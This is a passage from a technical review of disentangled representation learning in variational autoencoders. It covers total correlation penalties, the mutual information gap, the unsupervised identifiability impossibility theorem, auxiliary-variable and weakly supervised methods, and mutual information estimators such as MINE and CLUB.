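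Chen et al. (2018) attributed the separation to the TC penalty because changing the other terms had little effect. Setting α, the weight on the mutual information term, to zero made no significant difference. Neither did replacing the fixed prior with a flexible one, which has much the same effect as ignoring the dimension-wise KL. Across values of β, β-TCVAE models with lower TC also separated the factors better. The relationship was weaker for the β-VAE, where a high β also removes information that the coordinates need.

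### Three ways to compute the penalty

Computing q(z) exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset, and the three main methods differ mostly in how they avoid this.

β-TCVAE uses an estimate called minibatch-weighted sampling. For a batch of M examples n₁,…,n_M, with one draw zᵢ for each, the estimate is:

E[ log q(z) ] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ log [ (1/(NM)) Σₘ q(zᵢ|nₘ) ]

Applying the same formula to each coordinate gives estimates of log q(zⱼ). Subtracting these from the estimate of log q(z) gives the TC, without a second network or extra settings.

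The estimate of q(z) is biased low because the weights in the inner sum add up to 1/N instead of 1. Taking the logarithm adds more downward bias, since the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The constant log(NM) shifts the estimated TC without affecting the gradient, so training can still reduce the TC even though the reported value is wrong. The weighting within the batch does affect the gradient, because the example that produced zᵢ has the same weight as the others although it makes up only 1/N of the dataset.

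*A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the weights. The example that produced z gets a weight of 1/N, and each of the others gets (N − 1)/(N(M − 1)). With N = 1,000 examples and batches of M = 100, these weights are 0.001 and about 0.0101, and they add up to 1 across the batch. This makes the estimate of q(z) unbiased, although its logarithm is still biased. The practical benefit may be small, because Chen and colleagues had also tried an estimate with unbiased weights and found that it performed about as well as the biased one.

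Batch estimates fail when the batch does not contain the example that produced z. During training, the distributions q(z|n) become narrower and overlap less, so a z drawn from the distribution of an example outside the batch has almost no probability under the distributions of the examples inside it. Kim and Mnih obtained negative estimates of TC this way even with batches of 10,000, although the true TC cannot be negative.

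Their own method, FactorVAE, estimates TC with a discriminator trained on original and shuffled representations. It adds γ times the TC to the ordinary VAE penalty, which already contains the TC once, so its objective equals that of β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ. This requires training a second network alongside the VAE, in their case one with six layers of 1,000 units. The discriminator consistently underestimated the TC, but the true TC still fell during training, and it fell further with a higher γ. The method can be sensitive to network design. When Chen and colleagues used fully connected layers on dSprites, a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes, FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE, despite twice as many training steps and a search over weights from 1 to 80.

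Both methods use the KL divergence, which has the weakness of being infinite for two distributions that do not overlap, however close they are. *Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation* (Xiao and Wang, 2019) replaces it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples of one distribution have to move to match the other. On dSprites, this lowered the reconstruction error to 13.8, from 22.6 for FactorVAE and 27.2 for β-TCVAE. It also lowered a score for separation to 0.69, from 0.74 and 0.76 respectively, so the new distance gave a different compromise rather than a clear improvement.

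Kumar and colleagues avoided estimating densities altogether. Their method, DIP-VAE, penalises the covariance matrix C of the coordinates for differing from the identity matrix:

penalty = λ₁ Σ Cᵢⱼ² (over i ≠ j) + λ₂ Σ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

C can be computed from a single batch, so it adds negligible computation. The method has two variants: DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance of the means μ(x), and DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance of the samples z, which also includes the encoder's noise.

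Covariance measures only linear dependence, so coordinates can satisfy this penalty and still be dependent. DIP-VAE-I can also split one factor over several coordinates, because it pushes the variance of every coordinate's mean towards 1, which forces spare coordinates to encode something. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) left DIP-VAE-I out of a comparison because the method implicitly assumes that the number of factors is known. DIP-VAE-II allows spare coordinates to contain only noise.

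The table shows results on dSprites, which has five factors. The SAP score, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, measures how much better the best coordinate predicts a factor than the second-best.

| Method | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE (β = 60) | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II (strong penalty) | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

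DIP-VAE-II separated the factors nearly as well as the β-VAE, with about 30% less reconstruction error. DIP-VAE-I did better on CelebA, which has many more factors, than on dSprites. Its SAP score on CelebA was 3.69, compared with 3.72 for a β-VAE, and its reconstruction error was 0.090, compared with 0.157.

### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues also proposed a score for separation, the mutual information gap (MIG), which requires data with known factors v₁,…,v_K. For each factor, they compute its MI with every coordinate, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by the entropy of the factor. The MIG is the average over factors:

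MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ highest I(zⱼ;vₖ) − second-highest I(zⱼ;vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

Suppose the images vary in size, with four equally common values, and in position, with eight. A model with three coordinates has the following MI values, in bits:

| Factor | Entropy | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | (1.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.70 |
| Position | 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | (2.1 − 1.5)/3 = 0.20 |

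The MIG is (0.70 + 0.20)/2 = 0.45. The gap for position is small because both z₂ and z₃ encode it. If z₃ carried no information about position, the second-highest value would be 0.3, the gap would be 0.60 and the MIG would rise to 0.65.

Higgins and colleagues score a model by training a classifier to identify which factor was held constant, but their score does not detect this kind of duplication. Chen and colleagues found a model in which two coordinates both encoded rotation, in opposite directions. It scored higher than 75% of 200 models on the older score, but higher than only 26% on the MIG.

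The MIG compares coordinates for one factor at a time, so a single coordinate that encodes two factors can still produce large gaps for both. It also cannot reach 1 on dSprites, because an oval looks the same after half a turn and no encoder can distinguish the two rotations.

### Results on synthetic images

Chen and colleagues tested β-TCVAE in 2018 on two synthetic datasets whose factors were independent by design. dSprites contains 737,280 black-and-white images, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions in each direction. 3D Faces contains computer-generated faces that vary in horizontal angle (21 values), vertical angle (11) and lighting (11). In the evaluation, Chen and colleagues treated the shapes in dSprites and the 50 identities in 3D Faces as noise. They used β = 4 for the β-VAE and β = 6 for β-TCVAE, the values that had worked best in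 a search. They trained each method repeatedly from different random starting points.

β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG. Its best model on dSprites scored 0.53, barely above the 0.50 of the best β-VAE, so the advantage was mainly a better chance of a good result. Even so, about half of its runs could still perform poorly. In a further test, they varied only the angles of the faces and made some combinations up to four times as common as others. β-TCVAE still did better than the β-VAE, but all methods succeeded less often than with evenly sampled angles.

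Kim and Mnih ran similar experiments the same year with convolutional networks and ten runs per setting. To score a model, they held one factor constant and checked whether they could tell which factor it was from the coordinate that varied least. On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged 0.82 and the β-VAE 0.73 at about the same reconstruction error. Neither reliably captured shape, which has three separate values that a Gaussian coordinate represents poorly. On Shapes3D, the two methods had similar top scores, but FactorVAE reconstructed the images slightly better.

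Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, repeated the comparison with ten runs per method. The table gives the average MIG and its standard deviation.

| Method | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.18 |
| FactorVAE | 0.16 ± 0.07 | 0.30 ± 0.13 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.24 |
| β-VAE without independent noise | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

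The TC penalty raised the average on both datasets, but by no more than the variation between runs of the same method. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE did about equally well, as expected from their shared objective. Locatello and colleagues had already compared more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed can matter more than the choice of method.

The last row reports a test of whether TC explains the separation. An ordinary VAE adds noise to each coordinate independently. Simon and colleagues replaced this noise with a flexible distribution that lets the coordinates depend on each other for a single input. If independence over the dataset were the main cause of separation, separation should have improved, because the objective still penalised TC and the new distribution could match the prior more closely. Instead, the MIG fell by more than half on both datasets.

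They argue that independent noise makes each coordinate change the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by the others, which favours coordinates with distinct visual effects. They also point out that normalising flows, which are invertible networks trained to fit the distribution of the data, have the same TC term in their training objective, yet standard flows do not generally separate factors. The experiment shows that the explanation by Chen and colleagues is incomplete. It does not prove that perpendicular effects account for the whole drop, because the flexible noise may also have changed how much information each coordinate carried.

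A low total correlation (TC) does not guarantee that the factors are separated. Kim and Mnih point out that if all coordinates but one collapse to the prior, the TC is zero, but the remaining coordinate may still mix every factor it encodes.

### Independent groups of coordinates

Penalising the dependence between all coordinates also assumes that each factor fits into one coordinate. Colour, for example, has three dimensions. Li and colleagues found that when they required 12 independent coordinates on CelebA, a single coordinate represented the background colour, so the model could produce only a narrow curve of colours. They therefore divide the coordinates into groups and penalise only the dependence between groups. Grouping splits the TC exactly into two parts:

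TC(z) = Σ TC(z_g) + KL( q(z) ‖ Π q(z_g) )

The first part is the dependence inside each group g. The second is the dependence between groups, which Li and colleagues call the partial correlation. It equals the TC when each group has one coordinate, and it is zero when all coordinates are in one group, in which case the method becomes an ordinary VAE.

Checking coordinates in pairs can miss dependence, because two coordinates can together determine a third that is independent of each one alone, as in the earlier example of two coins and whether they match.

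Li and colleagues tested their method, PDisVAE, on 805 images of a square that varied in size and position. The square never appeared in two triangular areas at the top and bottom of the image, so its horizontal and vertical positions depended on each other. Both were independent of its size. With two groups of two coordinates, PDisVAE recovered 54% of the variance of the true factors, compared with 33% for β-TCVAE and 22% for a VAE. Their scores on an adapted version of the MIG were 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15, respectively. β-TCVAE spread both size and position over both groups.

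Grouping partly addresses the problem of correlated factors, because the model can keep two dependent factors in the same group instead of distorting them to make them independent. However, the penalty does not separate factors within a group. Li and colleagues note that if most women in a set of photographs have warm backgrounds, sex and background may end up in the same group. They also acknowledge that users may not know how many groups they need or how large the groups should be.

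Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, studied group size in more than 100,000 trained models. Their method, β-STCVAE, uses almost the same penalty as PDisVAE, but removes the ordinary VAE's penalty on dependence inside groups, which PDisVAE keeps. Single-coordinate groups tended to separate simple features, and larger groups more complex ones. On Shapes3D and a dataset of rendered cars, β-STCVAE had a higher average MIG than β-TCVAE, but its scores varied more.

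The group size with the highest ELBO fell and then rose as the networks became larger. Chen, Xiang and Wang suggest that a small network needs several coordinates to represent one complete feature, while a large one learns features too complex for a single Gaussian coordinate. Since the ELBO requires no labels, it could help users choose a group size. However, a higher ELBO does not reliably indicate better separation, because the β-VAE and β-TCVAE separate factors better than an ordinary VAE but achieve a lower ELBO.

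## Why independence alone does not identify the true factors

A representation can have a total correlation (TC) of zero and still mix every factor in every coordinate. Take two independent factors s₁ and s₂, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

Both new coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so the TC is still zero. But each coordinate now shares ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats of information with each factor. The rotation also leaves the fit to the data unchanged, because a decoder that first rotates z back produces exactly the same outputs.

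Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that fails this test. A program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The frequency of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2. Disentanglement researchers accept a few harmless ambiguities, such as the order of the coordinates and the scale of each one, but they can't accept a rotation, because it mixes the factors.

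When the mixing is linear, independence is enough to identify non-Gaussian factors. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where an extreme value of z₁ forces z₂ to be near zero. The rotated coordinates are dependent, so a search for independent ones finds the original axes. A neural network, however, can also bend the diamond back into a square, which gives independent coordinates that still mix the original factors.

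### The impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) considered two or more independent factors z that have a probability density. They proved (Theorem 1) that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z) almost everywhere.

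The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting vector with a matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only the third step, the rotation, mixes coordinates, and it leaves the distribution of independent standard Gaussians unchanged. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so there are infinitely many functions f.

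For example, let the loudness and speed of a voice be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A recording with loudness 0.9 and speed 0.5 converts to the Gaussian values 1.28 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.18. A quieter recording, with loudness 0.5 and the same speed, ends up at 0.5 and 0.5. Changing only the loudness has therefore changed both new coordinates. Over the whole dataset, these coordinates are still independent and uniform.

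If we replace the latent variables z with f(z) and put the inverse of f in front of the decoder, the model generates the same distribution of data. A method that receives only the data therefore cannot tell whether z or f(z) produced it, yet a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data would not help.

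Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that for any two variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function g(x₁,x₂) that is independent of x₁. One such function is the percentile of x₂ among all examples with the same x₁, which is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁. If independence were the only criterion, any single pixel of an image could therefore count as a true factor. Locatello and colleagues later added an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other.

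### What the theorem excludes

By the theorem, no method can recover the factors of every dataset from unlabelled, independently drawn examples if it assumes only that the factors are independent. A better estimate of TC or a stronger penalty would not change this, because TC is the same for z and f(z).

The theorem does not exclude success on a particular dataset, because real data may have structure that the theorem does not account for, and a model may be biased toward one of the many solutions that fit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires biases in both the model and the data, so that the solution the model is biased toward is the true one.

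The theorem also does not cover factors that depend on each other, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for them. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that if the decoder can be any function, no fixed distribution over z makes the model identifiable. Locatello and colleagues' theorem requires a density, which discrete factors lack, but discrete factors can have the same ambiguity. If Ana and Ben each read the greeting and the question equally often, the speaker is independent of the sentence. The speaker is also independent of whether the recording is either Ana reading the greeting or Ben reading the question, so a code could store this mixed property in place of the sentence.

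### Why autoencoders often find the right axes

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) do separate factors on some datasets. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the encoder adding independent noise to each coordinate, a design choice made for convenience. If the noise could be correlated across coordinates, rotating the encoder's output and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the training objective unchanged. Restricting the noise to be independent breaks this symmetry.

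They illustrate the effect with a decoder that has two coordinates and three outputs:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise with variances σₓ² and σᵧ² adds 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ² to the expected squared error, where 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared coefficients of x and y. The KL term of the objective in effect fixes the product σₓσᵧ. If the product is 1, the lowest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5, which the encoder reaches by giving x much less noise than y. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the sums of squares to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the lowest possible error to 52.4. Training therefore favours the original axes over the rotated ones. The best rotation, with an error of about 23.2, makes the effects of the two coordinates on the output perpendicular.

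These are locally the same directions as those of principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let a β-VAE's encoder add correlated noise. On dSprites, the model's score on a version of the mutual information gap (MIG) fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. Simon and colleagues later found the same effect with a more flexible kind of noise.

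This preference depends on how strongly each factor changes the image, which need not match what people regard as a factor. If two factors have perpendicular effects of equal strength, every rotation is penalized equally and the preference disappears. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) exploited this dependence by slightly altering each image in standard datasets, which preserved the factors but changed the structure of the variance. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to separate the factors, while a method not based on VAEs did as well as before. Success on the standard datasets is therefore weak evidence that a VAE will separate the factors of a new dataset.

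### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also measured how well six of the methods work in practice: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets more information through during training. They trained each method on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per setting, which makes 12,600 combinations. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it (with added colour, noise or painted backgrounds), Shapes3D, a set of car images and a set of toy images. Every model had the same network architecture and ten coordinates.

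No method was consistently best. The choice of objective explained on average 37% of the variance in the separation scores, and objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often beat a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

Users cannot pick out the good runs with the separation scores, because computing those scores requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tried to replace the scores with quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and the estimated TC. None of these reliably indicated which models had separated the factors.

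Another experiment tested whether settings that work for one dataset and separation score also work for others. Each of 10,000 trials picked the method and regularization strength that scored highest for one seed, dataset and separation score. The trial then compared a model trained with those settings from a different seed against a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the transferred settings did at least as well.

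| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same separation score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different separation score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Reaching 80.7% requires labels for the dataset in question. Someone who tunes a method on a labelled dataset and then applies it to an unlabelled one can expect at most about 59.3%, compared with about 50% for a random choice.

During training, the methods penalise dependence in the sampled code, which includes the encoder's noise, but users usually take the mean code, which does not. As the penalty became stronger, the TC of the sampled code generally fell, while the TC of the mean code generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly.

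Noise can hide dependence when a coordinate carries almost no information. Suppose the means of two coordinates each have variance 0.01 and their correlation is 0.99, which gives a total correlation (TC) of 1.96 nats. If the encoder adds independent noise with variance 1 to each coordinate, the correlation in the sampled code drops to about 0.01 and the TC to almost zero. Anyone who uses the means should therefore measure dependence between the means.

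Locatello and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models with higher separation scores need fewer labelled examples for later tasks. They caution that few of the models were well disentangled. They also fixed the penalty strengths in advance, and other values might have favoured some methods. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covers more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same conclusions.

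### Auxiliary variables and time

Additional observations can rule out the false solutions. In the rotation example, suppose the recordings come from two sessions. Both factors have variance 1 in the first session, but in the second, s₁ has variance 4 and s₂ still has variance 1. The rotated coordinates are independent in the first session, but in the second their covariance is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5 and their correlation is −0.6. Requiring independence within each session therefore excludes the rotation.

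Khemakhem and colleagues generalised this idea to nonlinear decoders. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, uses an additional observed variable u, such as a class label or the time at which an example was recorded. The prior over z depends on u instead of being fixed. Their proof makes three main assumptions:

1. The factors are independent once u is known, and each has a distribution from an exponential family, such as a Gaussian, with parameters that depend on u.
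2. The decoder never maps two different values of z to the same output, apart from noise that is independent of z.
3. The variable u takes enough values with sufficiently different effects. If there are n factors and u changes k parameters of each, at least nk + 1 values are necessary.

For five Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, this requires at least 11 values of u. With some further smoothness conditions, the model then recovers the true factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. If u affects only some of the factors, it does not meet the third assumption. Shifting only the means of Gaussian factors is also not enough, because the rotated coordinates then remain independent for every value of u.

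Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial data with five sources and 40 time segments, in which the distribution of each source changed from one segment to the next. The average correlation between recovered and true sources was above 0.95, whereas an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. The data were designed to meet the assumptions of iVAE's guarantee, which also requires unlimited data and an encoder flexible enough to match the true distribution of z given x. The original paper extended the guarantee to discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

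Correlations over time can help identify the factors even if the distributions never change. Suppose s₁ varies slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one moment to the next, and s₂ varies quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated at any single moment, but z₁ now and z₂ at the next moment have a correlation of ½(0.1 − 0.9) = −0.4. If both factors varied at the same speed, this correlation would be zero and we again could not detect the rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that extend both uses of time to nonlinear mixtures.

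### Pairs that differ in a few factors

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) used pairs of images that differ in some factors and share the rest, such as two nearby frames of a video of a robot arm. They describe the second image as produced by an intervention that resets a random subset of the factors. If only one factor changes, the correct representation changes in one coordinate, but a rotated representation usually changes in several.

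Pairs of observations that differ in only some factors can provably identify the factors, even without a record of which ones changed. The factors must be independent and continuous, and the decoder must be smooth and invertible. The number of factors that change must be known and constant. The changes must also be varied enough that, for each factor, there is some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. If the speaker and the microphone always change together, no set of pairs can separate them.

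The practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know how many factors change. For each pair of images, it works as follows:

1. Encode both images and compute, for each coordinate, the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence.
3. Treat coordinates below the threshold as shared, and replace their two distributions by an average.
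4. Decode both images and train with the usual β-VAE objective.

With divergences of 5.0, 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is 2.55, so the method averages the second and third coordinates and leaves the first unchanged. Both images then have the same values in the coordinates that the method treats as shared.

Across more than 15,000 models and five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot, the pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably. Users could also select good models without labels for the factors, which the earlier study had found no way to do.

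*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) divides disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A coordinate is consistent if its factor stays fixed whenever the coordinate does, and restrictive if changing it changes no other factor. Pairs of examples known to share a factor guarantee consistency for that factor, and pairs known to differ only in that factor guarantee restrictiveness. One kind of pair therefore guarantees only one of the two properties for a single factor, but either kind guarantees both if it is available for every factor. For example, if every coordinate is consistent, no factor can depend on another factor's coordinate, so every coordinate is also restrictive.

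### Restrictions on the decoder

Some of the strongest results of 2025 and 2026 don't require labels, paired examples or time-ordered data. Instead, they restrict the decoder, which the impossibility theorem allows to be any function.

Simon and colleagues explicitly assume the perpendicular effects found in VAEs. At every point, a small change in one factor must change the data in a direction perpendicular to the changes that the other factors cause. The decoder must also be invertible and very smooth, and a further technical condition excludes interactions that appear only when several factors vary together. Under these assumptions, if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, they are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

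More surprisingly, their result also covers dependent factors, which are identifiable if each factor has a limited range and every combination of values can occur. This condition is close to the factorised support of Roth and colleagues. Perpendicular effects alone would not be enough. For example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field has perpendicular effects in both Cartesian coordinates and polar ones (distance and angle from the centre). Only the Cartesian coordinates allow every combination, because the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners. On a round field, only the polar coordinates would allow every combination.

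Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the restriction fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Adding a penalty for effects that were not perpendicular often brought recovery close to perfect, and dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones. These findings are compatible with the impossibility result because that theorem concerns arbitrary decoders, although Simon and colleagues present them as a challenge to it. It is still unknown how often real factors have perpendicular effects. Lighting and skin tone in a photograph of a face are unlikely to, because brighter lighting and lighter skin both brighten many of the same pixels.

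Requiring the decoder to be invertible is also a strong assumption. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) points out that a globally invertible decoder is the wrong model for data with a non-trivial topology. For instance, an object looks the same after a 360-degree turn, so a decoder that takes the angle as a number from 0 to 360 gives the same image at both ends and can't be inverted. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves that groups of coordinates can be identified by how each group acts on the data, even when the decoder is not invertible and with only minimal assumptions about the distribution of the factors.

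Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, allows decoders that are neither invertible nor continuous. The decoder must be piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the space of z into regions and applies one linear formula plus a constant in each, as networks with the common ReLU activation do. The distribution of z must be a mixture of Gaussian clusters, which play the role of the variable u in iVAE, except that nobody needs to observe which cluster an example came from. Wu assumes that:

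- no two combinations of a cluster and a formula produce the same Gaussian in the data;
- each formula has a boundary in the data at which it alone switches on or off;
- no change of coordinates, other than leaving everything as it is, maps the mixture onto itself.

The usual VAE prior, a single standard Gaussian, fails the last condition because rotations leave it unchanged. Two clusters are generally enough to meet the condition, whereas iVAE needs more than 2n values of the auxiliary variable u for n Gaussian factors whose means and variances change with u.

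Under these assumptions, the data determine the decoder and the distribution of z up to one linear transformation and a shift. That transformation can still be a rotation, so these assumptions alone do not separate the factors. Separating them requires further conditions, including that the factors are independent within each cluster. Wu's theory also assumes that the data distribution is known exactly and that there are as many latent coordinates as data coordinates, whereas an image has far more pixels than factors.

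## Penalising mutual information between two parts of a representation

Engineers who know which factors they want to separate can split the representation in advance. A speech model, for example, can have a block a for the speaker and a block b for the words. The training objective then usually has four parts:

loss = reconstruction error from a and b + error in predicting the speaker from a + error in predicting the words from b + λ I(a;b)

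The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on the mutual information (MI) between the blocks. If a determines the speaker s, the data-processing inequality gives:

I(s;b) ≤ I(a;b)

Reducing the mutual information between the blocks to zero therefore removes information about the speaker from the word block. By the same argument, it removes information about the words from the speaker block if the word block determines the words. This works only when the factors are independent. For correlated factors, the conditional penalty of Funke and colleagues is more suitable.

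I(a;b) is hard to compute because the densities of the blocks are unknown. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that exact computation is feasible only for discrete variables and a few known families of distributions. Older estimators sort values into bins or use distances between neighbouring points. They become unreliable when the blocks have many dimensions, and their gradients, which the encoder needs for training, are hard to calculate.

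### MINE, a lower bound

Belghazi and colleagues' estimator, MINE, trains a network called a critic, which assigns a number T(a,b) to every pair of blocks. It uses a bound by the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, which holds for any T with finite averages:

1. Let Z be the average of e^T over independent pairs, drawn from p(a)p(b).
2. Define g(a,b) = p(a)p(b) e^T(a,b) / Z. Dividing by Z makes g a probability distribution.
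3. Expand the divergence between the genuine pairs and g: KL( p(a,b) ‖ g ) = I(a;b) − E_genuine[T] + ln Z.
4. Since a KL divergence is never negative, I(a;b) ≥ E_genuine[T] − ln E_independent[e^T].

The bound equals the MI when T is the logarithm of p(a,b) / [ p(a)p(b) ], plus any constant. In the corpus of Ana and Ben, this logarithm is ln 1.6 for the common combinations and ln 0.4 for the rare ones, so the bound is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A poorer critic that outputs 0.2 and −0.2 instead gives a bound of only 0.10 nats.

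In each training step, MINE shuffles the blocks within a batch to get independent pairs and adjusts the critic to raise the bound. The gradient is biased because it divides by a batch average, so Belghazi and colleagues replace this average with a moving average over recent batches. On 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, MINE came much closer to the true MI than a nearest-neighbour estimator.

A lower bound suits tasks that raise MI, because the true value is at least as high as the bound. But when the encoder lowers the bound, the true MI may stay the same, as Funke and colleagues warn, because the bound also falls when the critic fits the blocks less well.

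A simple critic, T = w·a·b with one adjustable weight, w, shows how this can happen. Suppose a and b are always equal, and are −1 or 1 with equal probability. As w grows, the bound approaches the true MI of 1 bit. Now suppose the encoder moves the pairs to the four equally likely points from the earlier example of correlation, (−1,0), (1,0), (0,−1) and (0,1). The product a·b is then zero for every genuine pair, so the highest bound this critic can give is zero, at w = 0, and the penalty disappears even though the MI is still 1 bit.

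A larger critic would detect this pattern. But the encoder changes after every update, so even a large critic may lag behind it.

### CLUB, an upper bound

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound for this reason. If an upper bound reaches zero, the MI must be zero too. Their bound measures how much better a predicts its own b than the b of a random example:

CLUB = E_genuine[ log p(b|a) ] − E_independent[ log p(b|a) ]

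Subtracting the MI, which is E_genuine[ log p(b|a) − log p(b) ], leaves:

CLUB − I(a;b) = E_independent[ log p(b) − log p(b|a) ] = KL( p(a)p(b) ‖ p(a,b) ) ≥ 0

The difference is zero only if the blocks are independent, and can be large otherwise. For Ana and Ben, CLUB is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − ½(log₂ 0.8 + log₂ 0.2) = 0.60 bits, more than twice the true MI. If a value of one block and a value of the other both occur but never together, CLUB is infinite.

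In practice nobody knows p(b|a), so Cheng and colleagues train a network q(b|a) to approximate it. The same algebra gives the error of this learned version:

learned CLUB − I(a;b) = KL( p(a)p(b) ‖ p(a)q(b|a) ) − KL( p(a,b) ‖ p(a)q(b|a) )

The learned version is therefore an upper bound only while q fits the genuine pairs at least as well as the independent ones. Otherwise it underestimates the MI, by at most the second divergence, which measures how badly q fits the genuine pairs. If q ignores a completely, the estimate is zero whatever the MI. This can happen with the four points above. The average of b is zero for every a, so the estimate is zero if q is a Gaussian and only its mean can vary with a. If its variance can also vary with a, q can capture the dependence.

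Training alternates between improving q on genuine pairs and updating the encoder to lower the estimate. Each encoder update makes q slightly out of date, so it is sensible to update q several times per encoder update. Comparing every a with every b in a batch of N examples takes N² evaluations. Cheng and colleagues also offer a version that draws one random b for each a, which takes about 2N evaluations and gives the same estimate on average.

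They tested the estimators on 20-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true MI between 2 and 10 nats. The learned CLUB had the lowest bias, even though the exact bound is loose. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the exact bound is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), which adds up to about 34 nats over 20 such pairs with a total MI of 10 nats. The learned estimate was much closer to 10, so errors in q, a network with only 15 hidden units, must have cancelled most of the excess. A more accurate q would have moved the estimate away from the true MI.

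A penalty's effect on training matters more than its exact value. Cheng and colleagues split each image's representation into a content block and a domain block, penalised the MI between them, and trained a digit classifier on the content block. The images came from two domains, and only those from the first had digit labels. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the second domain. MNIST-M contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

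| Penalty | Type of bound | MNIST to MNIST-M | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (classifier trained on the first domain) | – | 59.9% | 67.1% |
| MINE | Lower | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| InfoNCE | Lower | 85.5% | 84.1% |
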